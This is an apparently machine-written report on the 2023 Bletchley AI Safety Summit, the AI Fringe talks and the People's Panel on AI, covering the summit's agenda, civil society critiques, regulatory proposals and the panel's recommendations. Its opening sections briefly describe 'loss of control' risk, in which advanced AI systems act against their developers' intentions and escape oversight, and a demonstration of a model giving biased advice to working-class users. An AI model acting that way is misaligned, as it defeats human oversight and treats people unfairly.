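# The AI Fringe and the People's Panel on AI at the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit

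## What the Bletchley summit set out to discuss, and who objected

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The AI Fringe, an independent series of talks and panels, ran in London the same week, mainly at the British Library. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, picked a small group of citizens by lottery and brought them to the Fringe. This People's Panel on AI followed both events and made recommendations. Much of the argument that week was about the summit's decision to focus on the most advanced AI models and the severe harms they might one day cause, rather than on the harms of systems already in use.

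### Guests, programme and Declaration

About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023), includes 27 foreign governments (among them China's), seven multilateral bodies, 40 companies and industry organisations, and 46 entries under "academia and civil society". Civil society means charities, unions, campaign groups and other organisations outside government and business. The technology news site UKTN pointed out in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) that half of the 40 industry entries had their headquarters in the United States.

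The organisers wanted to talk mainly about frontier AI. The UK government's scoping paper, *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. In late 2023 that meant GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, along with its rivals and later models. The definition has no fixed threshold, so the set of models it covers changes whenever a company releases a stronger one. In *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (2023), a commentary for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Davies and Birtwistle complained that nobody had an agreed way of telling whether a model was "frontier", and that a category that keeps changing is a poor target for regulation.

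The officials singled out two kinds of risk from frontier AI. The first is misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The second is loss of control, in which advanced systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and escape their oversight.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) lists eight roundtables for the first day, four on risks and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Three of the risk sessions dealt respectively with misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability and loss of control. The fourth, on the integration of frontier AI into society, combined election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. On the second day, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts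 while ministers from the participating countries held separate talks.

So societal harms were on the agenda. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the summit as Sunak's representative, insisted on this to MPs a week later (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said that the AI Safety Institute, the new government body for testing advanced models, had presented on bias and social harms at one of the roundtables. He also described a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the user was working class. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) reports that participants in the societal session, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, concluded that known frontier models already threatened democracy, human rights and equality. They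 also concluded that governments should clarify how existing rules apply and bring a cross-section of citizens into decisions about AI.

Still, this was one of four sessions on risk, and its subject was *frontier* AI in society. Software that rejects loan applicants or sends extra police patrols to a neighbourhood is usually much simpler, and the session's title did not obviously cover it.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has a similar balance. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it together with the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that AI is already used in housing, employment, health and justice and poses significant risks there, and they called for work on fairness, bias, privacy and accountability. They then singled out frontier models as a possible source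 of catastrophic harm, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to cooperate on the broad range of risks through existing forums. On frontier risks, they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, develop national policies in proportion to risk (with testing tools and more transparency from developers), support an international research network, and meet again in 2024. Clifford told the MPs that the Declaration was a communiqué and created no formal obligations.

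This helps to explain why two Oxford academics described the same summit in opposite terms. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), the legal philosopher John Tasioulas said the Declaration stretched the idea of safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the organisers had defined safety narrowly, around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had in effect ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. Tasioulas is right about the Declaration's opening paragraphs, but Mittelstadt is closer to the truth about what the new work would focus on.

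### The government's reasons

In their scoping paper, officials defined AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including psychological and economic ones, and named misinformation, discrimination and mass automation as real concerns. But they argued that a summit on these risks would duplicate work already under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and in national processes such as the UK's white paper on AI regulation.

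Frontier risks had no comparable forum. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives this some support, since it describes the existing bodies as mostly dealing with other aspects of AI governance or drawing their members from advanced economies. Nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI.

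Sunak made the case for urgency on 26 October in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He argued that AI does not respect borders, and that the only people testing the new models were the companies building them, which had an incentive to hurry. He said only governments could properly assess dangers to national security. He conceded that losing control of AI was unlikely, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. But he thought the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act anyway, and that countries needed a shared understanding of the risks before they could act together. In his evidence to the committee, Clifford argued for urgency because he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times the investment behind GPT-4, and because neither they nor anyone else could predict what those models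 would be able to do.

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that Clifford attributed the planned limit to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. For everyone else, the government pointed to its preparatory events, which numbered 24 according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023).

The weak point is the division of labour, which only works if the other processes do their share. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, pressed this point hard, noting that Britain's standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms was voluntary and had produced six reports in over a year. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, agreed that it was voluntary and needed further work. He also defended relying on existing regulators without an AI bill, saying the government had seen no evidence that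 they lacked the necessary powers. That may have been true of data protection, where the regulator had already taken enforcement action, but it did not adequately address harms that no regulator was pursuing.

### The open letter and the Harris speech

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the event a missed opportunity. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Cantwell-Corn's announcement of the letter for Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories. The union side included the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers,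 according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*.

The signatories complained about who was invited and about which risks would be discussed. These are separate complaints, because a government could invite trade unions to a meeting about bioweapons or hold a closed meeting with banks about loan discrimination.

They wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". The guest list supports much of this, since it includes no trade union. Some critics overstated the problem. One, writing for PoliticsHome, claimed that no human rights groups were in the room, although the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was on the list. Mozilla's foundation and AI Now, both named on the letter, also had places, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute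 and the Algorithmic Justice League. Mian told the committee that the split between civil society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction was "massively oversold". Yet a dozen of the civil society participants and academics who attended made much the same complaint about representation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which they issued on the first day, described them as a limited few who could not speak for the communities that AI affects.

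The letter objected to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers were now trying to shape the rules. It listed harms that people were already suffering: dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants by identity or postcode, authoritarian biometric surveillance, and predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it. Sunak had praised the use of AI against benefit fraud in his speech of 26 October. In Amnesty International UK's response, Damini Satija cited the Dutch tax authorities, whose discriminatory system for detecting fraud in child benefit claims had left people still waiting for justice years later.

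US Vice President Kamala Harris also argued for a wider meaning of safety in a speech at the US Embassy in London on 1 November, while the delegates were meeting at Bletchley. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and that they demanded global action. She then asked about an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She argued that safety had to cover the "full spectrum of AI risk".

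Harris's speech draws some of its force from widening the word "existential" to cover the ruin of one life as well as the end of humanity. This does not tell a government how to divide its time between the two, but the wider definition had practical consequences. Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, and Clark told the committee's witnesses that it would issue technical guidance to regulators on matters including algorithmic discrimination. Mian thought it slightly too early to say definitively whether the British institute would do the same. On 2 November, in her *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023), Harris said that the United States had also made it a priority for civil society to have an equal voice.

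### Would work on present harms prepare for severe ones?

The letter claimed that success against present-day harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". If true, this would resolve much of the dispute. In their communiqué, the civil society participants at Bletchley argued that laws that require independent testing, settle who is liable when something goes wrong and let regulators impose sanctions would protect people now, and that a society without them would be unprepared for anything worse. Davies and Birtwistle had made a similar case in September for testing before release, accountability for developers and public involvement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the communiqué, so this was not only the view of people who doubt that such risks are real.

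The claim seems right about legal powers. A regulator that can demand access to a model, bring in its own testers and block a release can use those powers whether it is checking for racial bias or checking if the model helps people make pathogens. The summit produced only a promise from nine developers to work with governments on testing their next models for extreme risks before release, and Clifford conceded that in theory they could walk away from it the next day.

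The claim is much weaker about what the testers then do. An audit for discrimination compares how a system treats different groups of people, and would not show whether a model can help to plan a biological attack. Testing for that requires knowledge of the most extreme threats, which Clifford said private companies do not have. Remedies also differ, because a court can compensate a worker whom an algorithm wrongly dismissed and make the employer change the system, but liability comes too late after a mass-casualty attack. Participants in the first day's roundtables therefore discussed measures with little bearing on loans or hiring. They wanted secure conditions for developing and testing new models. They worried about open release, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once others have copies. They also considered restricting some frontier development, or even pausing it, to guard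 against loss of control.

The same participants concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people. They judged that no current model posed an existential risk, but acknowledged that they had too little evidence to rule one out in future. It was therefore fair to call the risk "remote" for the models of November 2023, but this was a guess for their successors.

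A guest contributor to UKTN argued in *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) that people should take industry leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton at their word when they warn of danger, and asked readers to imagine tobacco executives being as open about smoking. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company can give a sincere warning and still profit from the rules that follow. In Oxford University's collection of comments, Felipe Thomaz of its business school saw the week's announcements as a lobbying victory for the largest firms, because requiring government approval before release would keep small rivals out. His view overstates what happened at Bletchley, because the testing agreement was voluntary and created no approval requirement.

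Ciaran Martin, another of the Oxford commentators, defended the summit more modestly. He wrote that he was no "doomer" and that killer robots were not at the top of his list of worries, but he thought the alternative to this summit was no summit. In his view, disinformation, bias in public services, cyberattacks and easier access to biochemical weapons all needed different solutions, and the next conversations would have to be broader and not captured by the existing technology giants.

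## How the AI Fringe was organised and what its participants argued

Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, organised the AI Fringe, according to Gina Neff's *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023). Neff, who ran a technology research centre at Cambridge, spoke at several sessions and led the strategy group of Responsible AI UK, a research programme that was one of the Fringe's partners. Aidan Peppin of Milltown coordinated the Fringe's programme. He had led work on public participation at the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to King's College London's *Art x AI collective intelligence collective governance*.

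The organisers later published the AI Fringe's own report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* (2024, "the Perspectives paper"). It has links to 24 partners, roughly half of them businesses or trade associations. They include Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays and the British AI company Faculty, as well as Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Academy.

The Fringe's organisers stated three goals: to gather the views of companies, campaigners and researchers on making AI safe and useful, to give all communities a platform, including historically underrepresented ones, and to improve understanding of AI so that organisations could harness its benefits. None of these goals required the Fringe to oppose the summit, and the third presupposes that organisations should adopt AI.

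King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023) described the Fringe as "independent from, but complementary to" the government's summit. But the same people moved between the two. The British Academy co-hosted an official pre-summit roundtable with the technology department on 12 October. On 31 October Neff went from the British Library to an afterparty at Google DeepMind's headquarters, where the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave a speech. Two days later DeepMind's head of policy and an investor hosted a dinner for people who had been at the summit and the Fringe.

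### Five days of talks

Each day at the British Library had its own theme, and Monday's was "AI for everyone" (Smith, *AI Fringe*, AIhub, 2023). Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, spoke on a panel about hype. A few days earlier, in Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023), he had argued that "narrow" systems are safer because people fix their goals in advance. His example was software that forecasts when hospital patients will go home, so that staff can free up beds. His argument is reasonable if the worry is loss of control, but software that scores loan applicants is also narrow and can still discriminate.

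Another panel that day discussed how to stop AI from entrenching privilege. Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub, described her journey to get into the UK and, as Neff recalled, asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. Critics had complained that Bletchley was closed to most people, but Bonyo's question applied to the Fringe too, since people abroad could watch online but needed a visa to speak in the room. Later, researchers from Responsible AI UK presented their consultations around the country and warned that discussions of responsible AI might ignore regional economies.

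Elsewhere in London, the British Academy and University College London held a free public debate on AI and good work. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, chaired a panel with members from the Institute for the Future of Work, the Publishers Association, the accountancy firm PwC and a law firm, but no trade unionist.

Tuesday's theme was "Defining AI safety in practice". The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, in conversation with the MP Chloe Smith, said of frontier models that "there is nothing at home in the circuits" and that they would never become conscious. A model does not need to be conscious to help with a cyberattack or to act against its developers' intentions, so although Shadbolt may be right, his point has little bearing on the dangers discussed at Bletchley. He also called for schools to teach a new kind of digital civics. The same day, the AI Standards Hub held a panel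 on technical standards, including for the safety of frontier AI, according to its *Standards for responsible AI (AI Fringe)* (2023).

On Wednesday, while delegates gathered at Bletchley, the Fringe's theme at the British Library was biology, people, culture and climate. The Institute for the Future of Work and Warwick Business School also ran a Fringe conference at the Shard that week, with speakers including representatives of the Musicians' Union, the Communication Workers Union and Prospect. In *AI as Co-Pilot?* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2023), Abigail Gilbert reported that a voice artist had lost much of her work to AI models trained on recordings from casting sessions. The models' makers had not told the performers, asked for their consent or paid them properly. A representative of the postal workers' union said that AI was making its members deliver more in each shift for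 no extra pay.

Speakers also worried about matching, in which software decides who sees a job advertisement or who gets a task. Rebecca Thomas of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said the commission was writing guidance to help employers use such tools lawfully. Gilbert pointed out that people cannot use their existing rights if they do not know that a system has discriminated against them.

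Gilbert used these cases to challenge Rishi Sunak's remark, at the end of the summit, that people should think of AI as a co-pilot. She argued that companies tend to design AI this way for workers who already have good pay and autonomy, while many others get software that monitors or replaces them. The two testimonies show that these harms already existed, though not how common they are. They also show that different remedies were needed, a right to consent for the voice artist and limits on how hard software can push the postal workers.

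The conference organisers were less sure about severe future risks. *Making the Future Work*, the Institute for the Future of Work's programme for the day, called the existential risk from "god-like" AI "ephemeral" in the introduction and "real" in the description of the first session. The organisers claimed more firmly that existing systems were already changing people's working lives.

Thursday's sessions covered work, safety, law and democracy. Wilson Wong of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, told the work panel that people and companies were asking "Is all of this up to me?" *AI Fringe Day 4* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2023) also lists speakers from Lloyds Banking Group and Faculty. In a separate session, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2023) brought together the British regulators for competition, communications, finance and data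 protection. They discussed their joint work on AI and a planned advice service, the AI and Digital Hub. Their ability to coordinate mattered because the government was relying on them instead of passing an AI law.

At a Fringe event in east London that day, Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's rights, called the neglect of children's needs a "glaring omission" (Queen Mary University of London, 2023). Friday's theme was what should come next. *Event Report* (Bergson, 2023) describes a panel on protecting creators and a discussion among artists who work with AI. The People's Panel also gave its first verdict that day.

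The Fringe covered potential catastrophic risks as well as present-day harms. NTI's *Report Launch* advertised a Fringe event on how AI tools for engineering living systems could contribute to a global biological catastrophe, a subject close to one of the main concerns at Bletchley. The speakers came from Google DeepMind, the University of Birmingham and Twist Bioscience, a biotechnology company.

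### The AI and Society Forum

On the Tuesday, some of the summit's critics met elsewhere in London at the AI and Society Forum. Promising Trouble, a social enterprise led by the technology writer Rachel Coldicutt, held the event at the Wellcome Collection. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, Coldicutt (2023) explained that she and others in civil society had spent the summer trying to make the summit broader and more transparent, and had concluded that they would fail. She argued that AI safety is mainly about power, because whoever writes global rules for AI can set new norms outside the limits of existing social contracts. She also thought technologists too often treat AI safety as a puzzle to solve.

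She wanted the Forum to serve campaigners and people with direct experience of harm, especially those not backed by a big institution. Afterwards, in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (2023), she counted 150 participants from civil society and 40 contributors across 18 sessions. They discussed racial bias, automation in education, AI at borders and in the justice system, labour organising, and how money and power flow through the technology industry. The stated aim was to write an alternative agenda for the summit, and Connected by Data ran a session on that.

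The AI and Society Forum was most likely independent of the Fringe, although it took place in the same week and involved some of the same people. Its organisers allocated tickets so that people under-represented in "the other events around the AI Fringe and Safety Summit" could come. Coldicutt did not mention the Fringe when she announced the Forum, and Promising Trouble is not on the Fringe's list of partners. By contrast, the Institute for the Future of Work, NTI and the British Academy all described their own events as part of the Fringe. However, Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) did list the Forum under the heading "The Fringe", after a mention of events at the British Library "and elsewhere".

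The Forum set aside some tickets for business, and its larger difference from the Fringe was in purpose. The Fringe gave many groups a platform, while the Forum brought together people who broadly agreed that the summit had the wrong priorities and asked them to write better ones.

### Technology companies as partners

The Fringe's partners had something to gain from how the public and politicians saw AI. Faculty called itself a founding partner and a "proud sponsor" of the series, and described OpenAI as its partner.

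Angie Ma, co-founder of Faculty, thought the summit was right to focus on the newest models and saw the Fringe as a way to bring more voices into the debate.

In their foreword to the Perspectives paper, the organisers responded indirectly to concerns about corporate influence. They called the mix of sectors "the essential factor to the event's success", because it made the Fringe as inclusive as possible and broadened the conversation. They added that they had never expected everyone to agree.

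The programme partly supports this. The Institute for the Future of Work was a Fringe partner and also signed the open letter against the summit, as it announced in its *IFOW November 2023 Newsletter* (2023). Its conference gave unions and workers a platform to criticise how companies use AI. Neff's diary contains no complaint that a corporate partner kept out a speaker or a topic, although Neff, as a speaker, might not have known.

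However, a company that shares a programme with its critics gains a reputation for openness, and it loses little if nobody has to reach a decision at the end. The mix of sectors made the Fringe a good place to air objections to corporate power but a poor one for organising against it. The Forum was better suited to organising, but fewer of the people whose behaviour it aimed to change were in the room.

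### Three views of regulation

The Perspectives paper came out in February 2024, as the government responded to the consultation on its AI white paper. Milltown Partners, Faculty, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data and Responsible AI UK formed the editorial team. Academia, civil society, industry and the People's Panel each had a chapter.

Each chapter summarises views within one sector but does not commit any organisation to them. The civil society chapter names six contributing groups, including Promising Trouble. The industry chapter names only its editor, Faculty, so readers cannot tell whether Google DeepMind, for instance, supported any particular recommendation in it.

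The academics favoured laws written for particular uses of AI. Marion Oswald, a law professor, recommended that legislation for the justice system define which uses are allowed, and that a dedicated body oversee how police forces buy and use AI. She argued that well-meaning officials can misuse a tool they do not understand. An officer who treats a probability as a fact may take action that the law does not justify. Stilgoe proposed a broader test for any AI technology that includes asking who benefits, who is left worse off and whether society can reverse it.

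Civil society groups wanted a comprehensive Act of Parliament. It would let regulators demand information about AI systems and enforce their decisions, and place legal duties on those who develop, deploy and use AI systems. The groups argued that voluntary codes of the kind suggested at the summit do not make companies put safety first. They pointed to transport and medical devices as a guide to the funding and powers regulators would need. In those sectors, regulators expect companies to document the case that their products are safe. The groups also wanted a separate bill on AI at work.

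Industry contributors asked for rules that were "context-specific, risk-based, outcomes-focused" and written in close partnership with companies. They supported the government's plan to work through existing regulators, provided the regulators had enough money, skill and authority. They wanted regulators to take the lead, and people to have a practical way to seek redress when an AI decision affects them. They argued on commercial grounds that firms trade with each other because they trust the law to limit how the other side can behave, and that unclear rules on AI weaken that trust.

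These positions overlap more than their labels suggest. An Act of Parliament could give powers to existing regulators and let each one write rules for its own field, which would give all three groups much of what they wanted. They disagree mainly over whether developers should have new legal duties, and how much say companies should have in writing them.

Civil society has the stronger case on developers' duties. If a flaw in a general-purpose model affects hospitals, banks and schools, three regulators can each restrict its use, but none of them may be able to make the developer fix it. The industry chapter partly concedes this, saying that some applications cut across sectors and suggesting a special unit to decide when they need their own regulation. But Oswald's policing example shows why a general law would not be enough, since someone would still have to decide what an officer may do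 with a risk score.

### The AI Safety Institute and severe risks

Civil society groups also thought the remit of the new AI Safety Institute was too narrow, because its focus on advanced and frontier AI left out other systems that could profoundly affect people's lives. They cited tools that the government had recently introduced to advise the public on pensions and tax. They feared, too, that the institute would study models such as GPT-4 only in the laboratory, when many risks arise from how people use a system in a hospital, in a government office or on a social media platform.

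The second objection is more persuasive, because a laboratory test can measure how often a model gives wrong tax advice, but not whether a pensioner will notice the mistake or find someone to correct it. The first is harder to judge, because the institute was one of the few public bodies trying to test for extreme threats, and asking it to cover every kind of AI could have weakened that work unless its budget grew. Another regulator could check the pensions tool if the government gave it the means.

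Like the summit's critics, the industry contributors wrote that talk of exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from the effects of AI on daily life. They considered existential risks important and thought the government should provide for them. But they argued that it should give priority to public concerns about present-day effects, because existential risks "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence".

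This reasoning is weak. An ordinary person cannot personally prevent an AI-assisted biological attack or rewrite her bank's lending software, but in both cases the public has influence through elections, campaigns and laws. The argument also benefits companies that sell AI, because people who think of AI as an everyday tool are more likely to adopt it.

The same chapter advised the government to present AI as "an evolutionary tool rather than a revolutionary force". This was a sensible precaution against hype in early 2024, but it also committed the government to a forecast of gradual change. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had told MPs that nobody, including the developers, could predict what the next models would do. If AI had then advanced suddenly, the government would have struggled to explain it to a public it had taught to expect gradual change.

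## How the People's Panel worked and what it recommended

Connected by Data designed the People's Panel around sortition and deliberation. Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population. Deliberation is a structured process in which they learn about an issue, discuss it and reach considered conclusions. Juries work in roughly this way, and the Panel's members later compared themselves to jurors.

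### Choosing the members

According to Involve's *Sortition*, organisers usually start by sending 5,000 to 10,000 letters to random postcodes, inviting people to register. Few people reply. In an example in the Sortition Foundation's *Why Sortition Algorithms?*, 10,000 letters produce about 400 replies for 50 places. These volunteers are not typical of the population, since older people, for instance, may have more time to respond, and a simple lottery among them would reproduce the imbalance in the panel. Organisers therefore set targets, such as equal numbers of men and women and a minimum from each region, and an algorithm draws a panel that meets all of them. This makes the selection somewhat less fair, because volunteers from groups that seldom reply have a better chance of being chosen than other volunteers.

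The Sortition Foundation recruited the People's Panel by sending details to an opt-in list of potential participants rather than letters to people at random, as Connected by Data's research director, Tim Davies, explained in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*. Over 490 people expressed interest, and the foundation drew 12. Half were women, their ages ranged from 22 to 70, and their ethnic mix broadly matched that of the UK, although all of them lived in England. The foundation also balanced the group by experience of AI, from people who could confidently explain it to newcomers. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies add that it took account of how deprived each person's area was, and that the members included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners. Twelve people joined the first meeting, but the organisers named only 11 at the end of the week and have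 since described the panel as having 11 members.

The Mozilla Foundation was the Panel's main funder. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery also contributed, and the Ada Lovelace Institute supported the project. Hopkins Van Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) announced on 11 October that the firm would facilitate the discussions, and that the Panel would give a public verdict on AI with recommendations for government, industry, civil society and academia. The project took six weeks to put together. The Panel had no connection with Greater Manchester's People's Panel for AI, whose nine members Manchester Metropolitan University had recruited at community roadshows that began in July 2022.

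### Four days in London

The members first met on Zoom for two hours on 25 October. Many of their positive examples of AI came from healthcare. Before hearing any speakers, they also asked how algorithms shape what people see on social media, whether AI would affect jobs, and whether it could get into the wrong hands.

The panel members travelled to London on Tuesday 31 October and began with the AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. At the British Library they heard Nick Clegg of Meta and Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*, followed by Nigel Shadbolt and Chloe Smith on AI safety. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation then helped them reflect on the day. They wondered whether smart speakers should have different default settings for recordings, and whether software could match the "sixth sense" people use in a job interview.

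That evening, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, Davies criticised the government's consultation before the summit. He wrote that it had involved few if any direct discussions with the public, yet officials were reporting that "public scepticism and fears" hindered AI adoption and seemed to think a communications campaign might help. The Panel's first afternoon suggested to him that people who learn more about AI may trust some uses more and others less, which calls for conversation rather than a campaign.

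The first half of this criticism is fair. The UK government called its engagement a "truly inclusive public dialogue", but the events it described were mainly for businesses, researchers, investors and organised groups. A member of the House of Lords complained separately, in City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan*, that the only elements open to the public were question-and-answer sessions on X and LinkedIn. The second half is less fair, because the line about scepticism came from a summary of contributors' views, which officials expressly separated from government policy. Other contributors in the same summary had asked the government to listen to the public.

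On Wednesday the members tried out ChatGPT and visited the Hopes and Fears Lab, where they talked one to one with scientists about AI and health, work, creativity and truth. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public, which ran the lab, reported that several members called these conversations a highlight of the week. At a Fringe session on public voice, the Panel asked whether the discussion should instead start from what is good for society. That evening they tried this themselves, with questions such as how people want to work, travel and learn. Some doubted that faster scriptwriting and film-making would be worth the lost jobs.

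On Thursday the members considered who should do what. They attended Fringe sessions on work, then watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary, in which the working groups reported their conclusions. They questioned a civil servant from the technology department, Martin Tisné from strategic initiatives at the Luminate foundation, Jack Stilgoe, and Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work. A panel discussion on democracy followed, with speakers from organisations including Adobe, UNESCO and the anti-abuse charity Glitch. The members ended the day by writing a "postcard from the future", according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). In the good 2028 they imagined, AI supported cancer research, raised crop yields and gave people with limited mobility some autonomy back, and people spent less time at screens.

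The panel members spent Friday morning on their recommendations and presented them at 13:30 at Friends House, near Euston station. The respondents included people from Google, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the trade association techUK. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, said some of the points were already part of the debate and the crucial one was the need to involve people.

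### How the limits of ChatGPT made members more hopeful

At the start, members associated AI with fear more than any other emotion, according to Tennison and Davies. By Wednesday evening several had grown more hopeful, partly because they had seen what AI could not do, although one was still "on the fence". When they asked ChatGPT who was prime minister, it answered Boris Johnson and gave January 2022 as the date of its last update. This was a big surprise for many of them, Davies reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*. ChatGPT also could not tell them the day's weather.

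This limit was already disappearing. Four weeks earlier, Lazzaro's *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose—again* (2023) had reported that paying customers could let ChatGPT browse the live web. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) announced a full search function for subscribers exactly a year after the Panel's first day in London, and by February 2025 anyone could use it without an account. One of OpenAI's examples was a weather forecast. The underlying lesson still holds that a model learns from data a company selected up to some date, and web search only supplements what it learned.

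The members' impressions of medical AI have dated too. One said that AI learns from existing data, and that where there is none it "can't be better than an existing doctor". Another thought it mainly saved time. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study published in April 2026 by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases. The model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for the physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The first member may still be right about conditions on which no data exist, but better diagnosis is a much larger benefit than saved time.

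Tennison and Davies attribute the members' hope to AI becoming "less magical, and more of a tool they could wield". This explains their hope better than AI's weakness does, since hope based on that weakness would soon fade. A facilitator also thought that a number of members left more confident that they could challenge AI when it worked against their interests. That confidence does not depend on whether ChatGPT can answer questions about the weather. Still, judging AI by a morning with the current product is risky, because later models may be much more capable.

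### The seven recommendations

Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published the recommendations on the day. In slightly shortened form, the Panel asked for:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the global south in regulatory collaboration.
2. A system of governance in the UK that puts citizens at the heart of decisions. Roundtables of scientists, ethicists, companies, civil society and others would provide evidence, and government and citizens would work with them on decisions.
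3. Awareness raising in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering risks such as social media addiction as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training, so that no one is left behind.
5. A continued national conversation on AI, which would include keeping the People's Panel.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
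7. Transparency from stakeholders at all times.

Most of these recommendations are aims that a government could accept without changing much. The Panel was most concrete in the two examples it gave with the fourth and seventh.

For the fourth, the Panel suggested a "tax pot" for training and reskilling, with contributions from employers. One person in the audience on Friday particularly liked this because it was specific. The Panel left open who would pay how much. A flat charge on all employers is simple to collect, but a care home that automates nothing would help pay to retrain call centre staff whom a bank replaced with AI. A charge on firms that cut jobs because of AI would be fairer, but those firms could deny that AI was the reason. Under either system, training would help workers only if there were jobs for them afterwards.

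The Panel's example for its seventh recommendation was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. An aircraft's recorder stores data throughout every flight, and investigators open it after a crash. In the Panel's chapter of the AI Fringe's Perspectives paper, Connected by Data described the AI version as a tamper-proof record of private activity that investigators and inquiries could see when this was in the public interest. A company could therefore protect its intellectual property in normal times but could not hide or rewrite the evidence after an accident.

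This is the Panel's best idea, because it would work for ordinary harms as well as severe ones. A record of the data that went into a system and the decision that came out could help a rejected loan applicant show discrimination, or help investigators trace how someone used a model in a cyberattack. But the record might show what a model did without showing why, and it would contain a lot of personal data. Somebody would also need the power to order a company to hand it over. And since a record helps only after something has gone wrong, people could use it to learn from near misses, but it could not replace testing for the worst dangers before release.

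The members wanted legislation, although none of the seven recommendations mentions it. According to the Panel's chapter, they called for laws "with teeth", looked to the European Union's plans and questioned why the UK was not developing stronger binding rules. In their postcard from 2028, they also imagined legislation with serious consequences for anyone who broke it.

### Red lines and the review of the week

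The members also discussed what AI should never do, and Davies listed their red lines in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*. AI should not increase inequality or division in society, profile people in ways that undermine equality, or abuse personal data. It should not replace human contact where that is the best option for society, or take over critical roles such as judge or juror.

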